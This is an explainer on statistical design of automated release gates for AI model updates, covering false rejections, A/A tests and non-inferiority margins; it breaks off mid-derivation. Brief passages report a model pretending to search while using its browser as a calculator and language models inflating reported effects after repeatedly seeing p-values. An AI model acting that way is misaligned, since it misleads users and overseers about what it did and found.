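# How to check that automated release gates for AI models do not reject identical models

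## What a release gate decides and what counts as an identical model

A release gate is an automated rule that passes, blocks or rolls back an update to an AI model based on measured results. Companies that run language models update them often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. Any update may cause a regression, a real loss of quality, safety or reliability compared with the model already in use. The gate is meant to stop such an update before many people depend on it.

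A release gate bases its decision on noisy measurements. A language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, a test set contains only some of the questions users might ask, and live traffic changes from hour to hour. So a gate will sometimes block an update that is no worse than the current model, an error called a false rejection. If a gate often blocks exact copies of the current model, it is responding to noise, and its decisions about real updates are unreliable.

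### One update, three places to stop it

Suppose a lab has trained a new version of its assistant to fix a fault in how it handles dates. The model in use is the baseline, and the new version is the candidate.

The gate first runs the candidate on a benchmark suite, a collection of test questions with scoring rules. Some gates compare the candidate's scores with fixed thresholds. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant built on language models. It promotes a build only if at least 80% of test tasks succeed and at least 95% of safety tests pass, with further thresholds for response time, cited evidence and context kept across a conversation. If a build falls narrowly short, the gate holds it for engineers to examine, and if a score is below roughly 70% of the required level, the gate rejects the build outright. Earlier builds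 had succeeded on 92–95% of tasks, at least twelve points above the 80% threshold, and Maiorano reports no spurious rollbacks in 38 runs. On the smallest suite Maiorano used, which had 59 questions, chance moves a score near 93% by about three points, so a healthy build will hardly ever score below 80%, but a build whose true success rate had dropped to 83% would usually meet the threshold too.

Other gates compare the candidate directly with the baseline. A rule that blocks any candidate that scores below the baseline has no margin, so it would reject nearly half of candidates that are exactly as good as the baseline.

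Safety tests can block a release at this stage as well. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". People sometimes make the decision themselves. OpenAI chose in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

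If the candidate passes, the lab may run it in shadow mode, where it answers copies of live requests but users don't receive its answers. In the next stage, called a canary release, the candidate answers a small share of live traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, explains that the small share limits the effect of a faulty version. If a version that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of traffic, it adds only 1 percentage point to the overall error rate. The gate compares the candidate's error rate with that of a control group still on the old version, and pauses the release or rolls it back if the difference is too large. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* lists the company's triggers for automatic rollback as error rates, latency, and processor use beyond set thresholds.

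*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's central service for such verdicts, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. For each change, the service runs a set of checks, for instance that the crash rate is not significantly higher in the canary, and returns a pass or fail. If one check fails, the whole evaluation fails. This rule is sensible for catching faults, but every added check gives an identical candidate another chance to fail.

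After full release, the lab keeps monitoring the model. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends alerts when live measures cross thresholds or when tests that used to pass begin to fail. A rollback at this stage affects every user. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on a Friday in April 2025, monitored early use over the weekend, and on Monday started a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The evidence is also weaker after full release, because there may be no control group left on the old version and the lab has to compare this week with last week. Anthropic admits in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its coding tool in spring 2026, that complaints about real faults were at first hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

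### How often chance alone blocks a release

The canary stage makes a convenient example. Let the baseline fail 10% of requests, and let the gate examine 1,000 requests in each arm (an arm is one side of the comparison). The null hypothesis is the assumption that both arms have the same underlying failure rate. Even if it is true, the two measured rates will rarely match. The standard error gives the typical size of the chance gap between them:

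√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1000 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 1000) ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points.

Suppose the baseline fails 100 requests and the candidate fails 118, a gap of 1.8 points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in the harmful direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.1. This is not the probability that the candidate is sound, which would also depend on how often candidates are bad. The gate blocks a candidate when the p-value is below the significance threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, blocking requires a gap of about 2.2 points, so this candidate passes.

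Such a gate should reject an identical candidate about 5% of the time if the lab calculated the standard error correctly. If the owner skips that calculation and just requires the canary's failure rate to be at most one percentage point above the baseline's, the gate rejects identical models slightly more than 20% of the time.

The opposite error is a miss, where the gate passes a candidate that has a real regression. If the candidate's true failure rate is 12%, the measured gap will scatter around 2 points, and the gate with the 0.05 threshold will block the candidate only about 44% of the time and miss the regression the other 56%. The 44% is the gate's power against a two-point regression. Requiring a larger gap before blocking makes false rejections rarer but misses more common. To reduce both, the lab needs more data or less noisy measurements. O'Reilly's *Best Practices*, a chapter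 from a guide to experiment platforms, suggests 80% as a good level of power, which in this example would take nearly 3,000 requests in each arm. Real systems can need more; in an account of its automatic feature rollouts, Uber estimates that it needs at least 18,000 users across both arms to rule out a 3% regression with 90% confidence, for a measure that averages about 0.8.

All of these rates rest on assumptions about the noise that can be wrong. The A/A test checks those assumptions directly. The lab repeatedly runs its full comparison with the same model and serving arrangements in both arms, and counts how often the gate rejects the model. According to O'Reilly, the p-values from many A/A tests should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 tests at a 5% threshold might produce one to nine false positives without cause for alarm. A single failed A/A test may just be bad luck.

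### Three meanings of "identical"

Two models may be identical in three senses, and an A/A test covers only the narrowest of them.

**The same weights, served in the same way,** often give different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always takes its most probable next word. The weights are the numbers that training fixes in a model. An A/A test exposes the gate to this variation. Servers process requests in batches, the size of a batch can change the order of the arithmetic, and computers round slightly differently when the order changes. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compares batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 prompts, treats batch size as the factor that produces this variation on a single graphics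 processor. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a user may therefore get two different answers to one prompt merely because other people's requests shared the batch. It also cites findings by Atil and colleagues that accuracy can vary by double-digit percentages across repeated runs of one test suite at temperature 0.

**The same weights served on different hardware or software** count as an identical model if the difference should not matter. Many real canaries fit this case. A lab may start the candidate on fresh machines while the baseline runs on machines that have been in use for weeks, or it may use a newer version of the inference engine, the program that runs the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies the engine as a source of variation in evaluation results. Google notes more generally that a gap between canary and control reflects differences between the two sets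 of machines as much as the change under test. One remedy, described in CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, is to compare the canary with a separate baseline group instead of the main fleet, so that start-up effects such as unusual memory use do not count against the new version.

An A/A′ test compares a model with itself under two serving arrangements. Its results need more interpretation than those of an A/A test, because a serving difference that should not affect the results sometimes does. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that OpenAI's Codex team ran evaluations on each type of hardware behind its coding assistant, noticed slight performance problems on some older machines, and removed those machines. A gate that rejected a candidate because of those problems would have detected a real fault, but in the hardware rather than the candidate.

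**Different weights of equal quality.** Almost every real update either falls into this category or is meant to improve the model. Two models trained from the same recipe with different random seeds may be equally good overall, while each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. Each such question is a flip. Suppose two equally good models differ on 40 of a benchmark's 400 questions, and each flip is as likely to favour one model as the other. A gate that blocks any candidate scoring more than one percentage point below the baseline will then reject the equal model about 21% of the time. If the lab's servers produce exactly repeatable answers, an A/A test, which compares a model with itself, will show no flips or rejections and so will not reveal this problem.

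A usable gate therefore has to tolerate all three. When the weights differ, the lab must also decide what "equal" means, because no finite test can prove that two models are exactly equal. The usual way to do this is to set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop in performance that the lab will still count as equal.

### A function that passed one day and failed the next

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose release gates for companies that build on someone else's hosted model, which the provider can change without notice. To test this, they wrote 25 prompts, mostly coding tasks, and ran each one three to five times by hand on several Claude models through the web interface. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable on both days, and the researchers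 took the failure as a sign of silent changes to the provider's infrastructure.

They may be right, since providers do make such changes and some have caused faults. But ordinary variation could also explain the observation. If nothing changed overnight and each of 25 prompts had a 5% chance of failing on any one run, then with one run a day, the chance that at least one prompt would pass on the first day and fail on the second is about 70%. Chishti and colleagues saw identical prompts pass every check in one run and fail in another, and they list normal randomness among the possible causes of drift. The stability of Sonnet 4.5 is only weak evidence for a change, since a different model may fail that test less often.

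One rerun would not settle whether the model had changed. If the function passes this time, the earlier failure may have been a fluke, or a real change may have raised the failure rate from 10% to 40%, which still leaves a pass more likely than a failure. If it fails again, the prompt may always have been unreliable. Telling a 10% failure rate from a 40% one with reasonable confidence takes about 25 to 30 runs on each day, and by the second day nobody can collect more runs from the first. The web interface also showed no exact version identifiers that could have established whether the model had changed.

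Another possibility is that the input changed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that evaluation runs that crossed midnight fed the model different text under nominally identical settings, and that the effect could be mistaken for a hardware fault. It is unknown whether anything like this happened with Sonnet 4. Running both arms at the same time with the same prompts rules out this explanation and several others.

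### What false rejections cost

The most obvious harm from a wrong rejection is delay. The candidate in the example fixes a fault, and users keep that fault while the gate holds the candidate back. If the lab ships weekly and its gate uses the one-point rule from the canary example, the gate will hold back about eleven sound updates a year. When an update is a safety fix, the delay leaves users exposed for longer.

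Engineers also have to look for the cause of each rejection, which can take a lot of work. In the Codex investigation, for example, a squad worked on nothing else from Monday to Friday, engineers triaged more than 100 user reports a day, and the team audited and removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a system on or off). They did find several smaller faults. After a false rejection, there is no regression to find, but engineers may take a long time to become confident of that.

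The most serious harm is probably the effect on the people who run the gate. Google warns that operators may disable or ignore a noisy canary process. Davidovič and Beyer report that in some incidents staff disregarded a canary failure and pushed a broken release, and they trace many of these cases to mistrust of complex automation. They also describe a subtler danger in blind retries, which arises because their service adjusts to a system's typical behaviour. If an engineer assumes that a failure is false and keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually treats its behaviour as normal and stops flagging it.

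## Setting a budget for false rejections

A false-rejection budget is the highest rate of false rejections that a lab accepts. The lab can start from a loss that managers understand, such as weeks of work per year, and divide it until each check in the gate has its own significance threshold.

### From the year to the single check

Suppose a lab ships 100 updates a year, and each false rollback occupies a small team for a week. If the lab is willing to lose an average of two such weeks a year, the gate may reject about 2% of sound updates. At that rate, the lab will still see five or more false rollbacks in about one year out of twenty. A lab that wants at most two false rollbacks in 95% of years needs a false rejection rate of about 0.8% per release.

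The 2% has to cover every stage at which the gate can stop an update, including the benchmark suite, the canary and the monitoring after full release. (A monitor that keeps testing forever will use up any budget unless its thresholds allow for that.)

Suppose the gate runs 20 independent checks, any of which can block the release. If each check rejects an identical model with probability a, the gate rejects it with probability 1 − (1 − a)^20. To keep that probability at 2%, a must be about 0.1%. At the usual 5% per check, the gate would block an identical model about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20).

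Rules without a significance test also count against the budget. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses for assistants that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate blocks a version if even one test case shows a critical fault, such as leaked personal data. If the current model leaks data in one case per 1,000, a gate with 200 test cases will block an identical copy 18% of the time. A lab may want this rule anyway, but it should also fix the leak in the current model, or the gate will keep rejecting candidates for a fault they didn't introduce.

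### Corrections for many checks

The Bonferroni correction divides the budget by the number of checks, which here gives 2% / 20 = 0.1% per check. It is valid however the checks are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The Šidák correction solves the equation above and gives 0.101%. It is exact for independent checks, but the gain over Bonferroni is negligible.

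Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 2% / 20, the next with 2% / 19, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. It can flag more checks than Bonferroni while keeping the chance of any false flag at 2%. But for a gate that blocks when any check fails, the two corrections always give the same verdict, because both compare the smallest p-value with 0.1%. Holm only helps engineers see which other checks failed. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains that Spotify uses Bonferroni because the confidence intervals that go with Holm are more complicated and hard to explain to product teams.

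Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the checks that fail. In an example from Spotify's *What is a False Discovery Rate?*, an analyst who rejects 20 hypotheses while holding this rate at 5% should expect about one to be a false rejection. *Design of Bayesian A/B Tests Controlling False Discovery Rates and Power* (2023) favours this approach because many A/B tests already lack power and stricter corrections reduce it further.

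The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual method for controlling the false discovery rate, sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with k × 2% / 20. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that threshold, then flags the checks with the k smallest p-values. When the model is identical, every flag is false, so holding the false discovery rate at 2% also limits the chance of blocking an identical model to 2%. The procedure is better than Bonferroni at catching a broad, mild regression. If ten of the 20 checks have p-values just under 1% and the rest are higher, Benjamini–Hochberg blocks the release and Bonferroni lets it through.

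Checks on the same model are rarely independent, because they often share questions or traffic. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of checks has a correlation of 0.5, 20 checks at 5% block an identical model about 34% of the time, compared with 64% if the checks were independent. With perfect correlation, the rate is 5%. Bonferroni stays within budget but becomes stricter than necessary, as its false-rejection rate falls from 2% to about 1.5% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.1% at perfect correlation. Šidák and Holm behave almost identically to Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg also stays within budget under the usual kinds of positive correlation, but under the worst possible form of dependence its rate with 20 checks could reach about 7%.

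So moderate correlation is little reason to abandon Bonferroni. If several checks are near-duplicates, it is simplest to remove some of them.

### One pooled test or many vetoes

A strict threshold for each check makes regressions harder to catch. At a false rejection rate of 0.1%, a check blocks a model only if its score drops by more than 3.09 standard errors. A single test with the whole 2% budget would block it at a drop of 2.05 standard errors. Whether to pool the checks into one test depends on the kind of regression the lab expects.

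A gate might run 20 independent checks of equal precision, each with a 0.1% false rejection rate. If an update lowers every score by one standard error, the separate checks detect it 31% of the time, while one pooled test on the average score detects it 99% of the time. If the update instead lowers a single score by four standard errors and leaves the others unchanged, the separate checks detect it 82% of the time and the pooled test 12%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of several ways to combine benchmarks (*When LLMs get significantly worse*, 2026).

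This suggests pooling the general capability benchmarks, where the overall level matters most, and keeping separate vetoes for harms that would be unacceptable even if the average were good. The shares need not be equal. A lab with a 2% budget might give 1% to four safety checks (0.25% each), 0.5% to one pooled capability test, and 0.5% to five reliability checks (0.1% each). Bonferroni's argument still applies, because the shares add up to 2%.

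A check with a larger share of the budget blocks at a smaller drop. Each safety check in this example now blocks at a drop of 2.81 standard errors instead of 3.09, which raises its chance of catching a true drop of 3.5 standard errors from 66% to 76%. The improvement is modest, and collecting more safety data would often help more. The lab has to fix the shares before it sees any results. Otherwise it could move budget to whichever check happened to look bad.

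*Ranking by Lifts* (Basu and Berman, 2024) gives a formal rule for treating A/B tests unequally. The rule ranks tests by the ratio of the expected gain to the cost of a wrong rejection, while controlling the false discovery rate. A lab could likewise give a larger share of its false-rejection budget to checks that prevent a lot of harm for each false rollback they cause.

### Blocking on evidence of harm, or blocking without proof of safety

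Every check so far blocks a candidate only when the data show that it is worse. With a 5% threshold, such a check blocks if the score drops by more than 1.645 standard errors, and its false-rejection rate stays at 5% whether the test has 100 questions or 100,000.

The alternative is to block unless the data show that the candidate is acceptable. The lab chooses a non-inferiority margin M and passes the candidate only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the score difference is above −M. Let D be the candidate's measured score minus the baseline's, and SE its standard error. With a one-sided 5% test, the candidate passes if

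D − 1.645 × SE > −M.

For an identical model, D/SE follows a standard normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the chance of passing is

P(D/SE > 1.645 − M/SE) = Φ(M/SE − 1.645).

With a margin of 1 point and a standard error of 0.5, an identical model passes with probability Φ(0.355) = 64%, so the gate rejects it 36% of the time. The 5% in this design limits misses, meaning that a candidate that is a full margin worse passes at most 5% of the time. Reducing false rejections to 2% while keeping that limit would require a standard error of about 0.27 points or less.

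With several checks, the two designs need different corrections. A gate that blocks on evidence of harm gives an identical model many chances to fail, so the lab divides the significance level among the checks. Under the non-inferiority design, a candidate must pass every check. A bad candidate has at most a 5% chance of getting through, however many checks there are, because it must pass the one on which it is truly worse. The significance level therefore needs no correction, but good candidates are also more likely to fail as checks are added. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* gives the example of ten independent metrics with 80% power each, where a harmless change passes all ten only about 11% of the time. To limit these failures, the lab divides the allowed failure rate among the checks. With 20 checks and a 2% budget, an identical model must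 pass each check 99.9% of the time, which requires a standard error of about 0.21 points for a 1-point margin.

Spotify's published rule uses both designs. It recommends shipping a change only if all of these conditions hold:

- at least one success metric, which the change was meant to improve, is significantly better
- every guardrail metric, which the change must not harm, is significantly non-inferior
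- no success, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse
- no test of the experiment's own validity fails, such as the test for an uneven split of users.

Schultzberg and colleagues give the tests for deterioration and validity a separate error budget and divide it equally among them. In their simulations, a 5% budget divided among 14 such tests leaves about 0.36% for each. A lab can't use the whole rule for routine model updates, because the first condition would reject an identical model at least 95% of the time at the usual 5% level. That condition makes sense for a new product feature, which should improve something, but the lab would drop it for an update that only has to do no harm.

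The main argument for the non-inferiority design is that an imprecise test can't help a bad candidate pass. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates release rates for a candidate that is 20 points worse, with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10. A gate that blocks only on evidence of excess harm releases this candidate 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority gate releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

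They also simulate a model tested on 32 groups of 512 questions each. It improves on 31 groups but exceeds the 2-point tolerance by 0.2 points on one. The first kind of gate, with a Bonferroni correction, releases the model in 99.7% of trials, and the second kind releases it in 2.6%. Hardly any test of that size could detect a 0.2-point excess, so the contrast is less alarming than it looks. But the first gate's release rate was already 93% with one group and rose as the correction became stricter, which shows that protecting against false rejections can increase misses.

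The non-inferiority design can also fail. In the same paper's experiments with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the gate rejected every candidate. It used only 35 to 37 test images per digit, a tolerance of 3 points, and a very cautious confidence bound. With so few images, that bound is about 41 points wide at the 5% level, so a candidate would have had to beat the existing model by about 38 points on every digit. The existing model got about 95% right, so no candidate could have passed. An A/A test would have revealed this before anyone trained a candidate.

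Looking for evidence of harm also takes less data. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* notes that guardrails tested only for deterioration don't increase the sample size an experiment needs. Such a gate still needs a minimum sample size, because otherwise a team could get a bad model through by testing it on very little data.

The gate in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) can issue a certificate that any loss is below the tolerance, or an alarm that the loss is above zero. When the data support neither, the lab knows it needs more data and can hold the update without treating it as faulty. Most labs would seem to do best by rolling back on an alarm, requiring a certificate only for the few checks where a miss would be very harmful, and extending the test when the gate issues neither.

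A margin can also let small losses add up over many releases. Ten updates that each lose half a point would all be within a 1-point margin but would lose five points in total. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed older model, or keeping a running total of the losses allowed.

### The hidden rate in a fixed threshold

A fixed rule, like the one-point rule in the earlier canary example, also has a false-rejection rate, though nobody chose it. If the gate blocks on any drop of more than 1 point, an identical model fails with probability Φ(−1/SE), which depends only on the measurement noise. The table compares this rule with the other two designs. Each cell gives the false-rejection rate for an identical model, then the miss rate for a candidate that is truly 2 points worse.

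| Standard error (points) | Block on a significant drop (5% level) | Block on a drop of more than 1 point | Block unless shown to be within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% / under 0.1% | under 0.1% / under 0.1% | 0.9% / under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 5% / 0.9% | 2.3% / 2.3% | 36% / under 0.1% |
| 1 | 5% / 36% | 16% / 16% | 74% / 0.4% |
| 2 | 5% / 74% | 31% / 31% | 87% / 1.6% |

The fixed rule works well if the lab knows the standard error and keeps it small. A single 1-point rule meets a 2% budget when the standard error is below about 0.49 points. It can fail when someone applies the same threshold to both small and large benchmarks, or shortens the canary without changing the threshold. Kübler and colleagues saw one benchmark score move by more than half a point when they ran the same model on different hardware, and they warn that a tight fixed threshold might flag such harmless changes.

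In simulations with 20 to 200 test cases, Zeloni and colleagues found that a rule allowing a drop of up to 3 points rejected 18–44% of unchanged candidates. The formula gives nearly the same answer. With 200 cases, the standard error was about 3.4 points, which implies a false-rejection rate of 19%.

The paper's own gate estimates the probability that the candidate is more than 3 points worse. Its stricter setting sends the candidate to human review at a probability of 40% and blocks it at 80%. With this setting, the gate blocked or sent to review 24–49% of unchanged candidates, but blocked only 3–10%. It also promoted 22–35% of candidates that were truly 5 points worse, compared with 29–42% for the fixed rule. With so few cases, better statistics can only reduce one type of error by increasing the other.

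### How many rollbacks are false

A 5% false-rejection rate does not mean that 5% of rollbacks are false. Suppose 10 of the lab's 100 yearly updates are truly worse, and the gate has 80% power and a 5% false-rejection rate. It blocks 8 of the 10 bad updates and 4.5 of the 90 sound ones. So 4.5 of 12.5 rollbacks, or 36%, are false. In general, if π is the share of updates that are sound and α the false-rejection rate, the false share of rollbacks is

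απ / (απ + power × (1 − π)).

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) uses this formula to correct a common misreading of p-values in product experiments, where the risk is a false success. If 10% of a company's ideas truly work, 22% of its statistically significant improvements would be false with 80% power, and 53% with 20% power. The 22% is lower than the 36% above because the paper uses a 2.5% threshold, which counts only the false positives from a two-sided 5% test that look like improvements.

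Rates estimated from real data are similar. Berman and Van den Bulte, in *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2022), analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on Optimizely, a commercial platform for testing websites. They estimated that 18–25% of effects significant at the 5% level were false, as were 28–37% of those significant at the 10% level. They attribute this mainly to the roughly 70% of changes that had no effect. With that share and 80% power, the formula gives 13% at the 5% level, so average power was probably below 80%. These figures don't apply directly to model updates, which may be harmful more or less often than website changes are effective.

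A lab can estimate π, its own share of sound updates, from the share of updates its gate blocks. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi rearranges the formula for the overall rate of significant results to give π = (power − block rate) / (power − α). If a gate with 80% power and a 5% false-rejection rate (α) blocks 12.5% of all updates, 90% of updates are sound. This works only if the lab has measured both error rates, and power depends on how large the regressions usually are.

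Rollbacks that barely cross the threshold are the most likely to be false. Sunaryono (2026) found the corresponding pattern in *BRIDGE* among accepted updates to conventional prediction models, including clinical ones. Across five collections of tasks, a rule that accepted any rise in the validation score was wrong in 12.5–25.6% of its acceptances. The rule was wrong 38–64% of the time for gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% of the time for gains above 2 points. Some of these errors arose because the same data were used both to select the update and to judge it. A release gate should therefore show engineers the size of a drop and its standard error along with the verdict.

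With the same amount of data, tightening the threshold reduces the false share but misses more regressions. If the lab in the example moves from 5% to 2%, false rollbacks fall from 4.5 to 1.8 a year, but power falls from 80% to 67%, so missed regressions rise from 2 to about 3.3. The change is worthwhile only if a missed regression does less harm than about two false rollbacks. Missing a serious safety regression could easily do more harm than that, in which case the lab should keep the 5% threshold for that check until it can collect the larger sample that a stricter budget requires.

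## Running A/A tests on the gate

A/A tests show whether the gate meets its false-rejection budget. They often uncover problems, even at companies with long experience running experiments. Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* reports that 10–15% of the metrics in a typical Microsoft product failed a check based on simulated A/A tests, and up to 30% failed in some products. Kohavi, Tang and Xu write in *The A/A Test* (2020), a chapter of their textbook on online experiments, that such tests "fail many times in practice".

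No AI lab appears to have published A/A tests of its own release gates. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) reports the most direct public test, on a gate for a language-model business-analysis assistant. The gate was not yet making real release decisions. Most other evidence comes from websites, where companies have run A/A tests for about two decades.

### The procedure in order

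1. Freeze the gate. Fix its code, thresholds, test questions, graders and traffic split, and note the version of each.
2. Write down the budget, the number of runs and the rule for judging the results.
3. Run the whole gate on two copies of the current model, after deciding which copy counts as the candidate.
4. For every run, record the size of each arm, each check's measured difference, standard error and p-value, and the gate's final verdict.
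5. Compare the share of rejected runs with the budget. If it is too high, use the recorded p-values to find the check or rule responsible.
6. After a repair, freeze the gate again and test it on fresh runs.

Freezing the analysis matters because people who can see the results tend to adjust it until it looks right. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports a test of this in which eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments from which any real effect had been removed. Each model could revise its analysis over ten rounds and saw the p-value every time. The models ended up reporting an effect in 9.6–12.5% of experiments, when the correct rate was 5%. When they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4–7.9%.

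An engineer makes a similar mistake by adjusting thresholds until the A/A runs pass and then citing the same runs as proof. Engineers can use A/A runs to set thresholds, as long as they test those thresholds on other runs.

The A/A test has to cover the whole gate because the combined verdict can be unsound even when each check is sound. The gate may lack a correction for multiple checks. It may also block a release when a job times out or a grader returns no score, and these blocking rules produce no p-value. Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, tested a combined rule at the video platform ShareChat that declared an experiment a success if any of several metrics changed significantly. A Bonferroni correction kept the rule's false positives at the intended level in synthetic A/A experiments.

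The lab can also use the A/A data recorded in step 4 to measure how much a metric varies, as Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) recommend in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*. The lab needs to know this to work out how much data it will take to detect a regression of a given size.

The lab can produce two identical arms in four ways, and each tests a different part of the gate.

### Rerunning the benchmark suite

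The simplest A/A test is to run the benchmark suite twice on the same model, with a new random seed each time, and give both sets of scores to the gate. The seed determines the random choices the model makes when it picks words. This test shows whether the gate's thresholds allow for prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question on different runs. If a language model grades the answers, it should grade each run separately, because its grades can vary too.

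Both runs use the same questions, so this design can't measure data noise, the variation that comes from which questions were sampled for the suite. It also can't show how the gate would treat two models with different weights but equal quality, and it reveals almost nothing if the servers give identical answers every time.

### Changing the hardware or the serving software

The second design is the A/A′ test, which Kübler and colleagues used when they reran an unchanged Llama model on different hardware or with a different inference engine. A serving difference may shift every run in the same direction, so it helps to run each setup several times and compare the average gap between setups with the variation within each one. If the gap is clearly larger than that variation would explain, the lab has found a real difference and must decide whether to fix or tolerate it.

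OpenAI has published something close to an A/A′ test, though not of a gate's verdicts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply, have the new model write another, and grade the result for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. To find out why some forecasts were wrong, they also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own conversations and compared the results with its behaviour in real use. Both arms used the same model, and only the system running it differed.

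That difference in systems caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was for a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful test system, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The likely cause was a difference between the test's sampling pipeline and the one used for real traffic, which they have since corrected. In a separate test on conversations with coding agents, the two sets of rates for GPT-5.4 agreed "just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

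A gate should therefore not compare a candidate's results from a test system with the baseline's results from real use. In the calculator case, the test system made the model look about 20 times better than it was, so a gate would have been more likely to miss a regression than to reject a sound model. For another kind of misbehaviour, the test system could make a model look worse than it is, and the gate could reject a sound model. Running both models through the same test system removes most of the problem.

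### Splitting logged traffic

The third design needs no new traffic. The lab takes a log of real use of the current model, divides the users at random into two groups, and runs the gate's live checks as if one group had used a candidate model. It can easily repeat this thousands of times. Microsoft's platform assigns users to groups with a hash function, which turns each user's ID into a seemingly random number. Changing the function's seed produces a new split of the same log. Microsoft's examples use 200 splits per metric, and its team finds that 100 are generally enough.

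Ren and Ahn used this design on a log of 8,537 turns (a turn is one message from a user and the reply) from 1,136 users. They split the users into halves 4,000 times and ran seven checks on each split. The first version of the gate treated all turns as independent and flagged any difference of at least two standard errors. It raised at least one false alarm in 98% of splits. Seven independent checks with correct standard errors would do so about 28% of the time, so the missing correction for multiple checks explains only part of the problem. The larger cause was that turns from the same user tend to be alike, and a few heavy users could shift a rate.

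They then calculated the standard errors from users instead of turns and used half of the splits to set a threshold for each check. On the other half, the gate raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time, within the 5% target.

The fix is convincing for this log, but all 4,000 splits contain the same 1,136 users, so the 4.5% describes the gate's behavior only for that period of traffic. A later period could contain new heavy users or a new kind of fault. Microsoft warns that a metric that passes one week may fail the next because of outliers. A stronger test would set the thresholds on one month's log and check them on the next month's.

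The simulated split should also have the same proportions as the real canary. Sherman and Singh (2021) show why in *Simulated Bootstrapped A/A tests*, where they apply a method they use at the streaming company Twitch to artificial data for 40,000 users. One metric was highly skewed, with very large values for a few users. The test produced too many small p-values when 95% of users were in one arm and 5% in the other. A 50/50 split reduced the problem.

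A small arm often contains none of the heaviest users. This makes its average and its estimated standard error too low, so an ordinary gap looks significant. In two equal arms, these effects largely cancel. With uneven arms, a gate that blocks when usage falls would reject too often, while one that blocks when response times rise would reject too rarely. An A/A test with equal arms would miss both problems.

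Splitting a log can't reveal faults that happen only in a live canary, such as mistakes in assigning users or starting new servers, because the logged users all received the normal service.

### A live canary with the rollback turned off

In the last design, the lab releases a copy of the current model as if it were a new candidate. The gate monitors the copy and records a verdict but cannot roll it back. Ordinary alarms should stay on, because the servers running the copy can fail like any others. This is the only design that tests every step from assigning users to making the final decision.

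Statsig's *Running an A/A Test*, written for customers of its experiment platform, recommends live A/A tests to check that data flow correctly and offline tests to check the statistics. Statsig runs offline tests every day, with 100 random splits per request.

Before looking at any metric, the lab should check that each arm received the planned share of users. Spotify's *What is A/A Testing?* treats a 52/48 split as a red flag when 50/50 was planned, though such a split is common by chance with only a few hundred users.

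Live tests are slow. If a canary lasts a day, running 59 in sequence takes about two months. The lab can run several small ones at the same time, but an outage or a surge in traffic may affect all of them, so they give less evidence than the same number spread over different days. One live test produces a p-value for every check, but these p-values come from the same users, so a single unlucky split can push several below the threshold together.

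### Why reruns need separate baselines

To save computing time, a lab might run the benchmark suite once as the baseline and compare 20 reruns with it. The 20 comparisons are then not independent, because they all share the random error of the one baseline run.

Let e₀ be the chance error in the baseline's score and eᵢ the chance error in rerun i, each with variance σ². The measured difference is

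Dᵢ = eᵢ − e₀,

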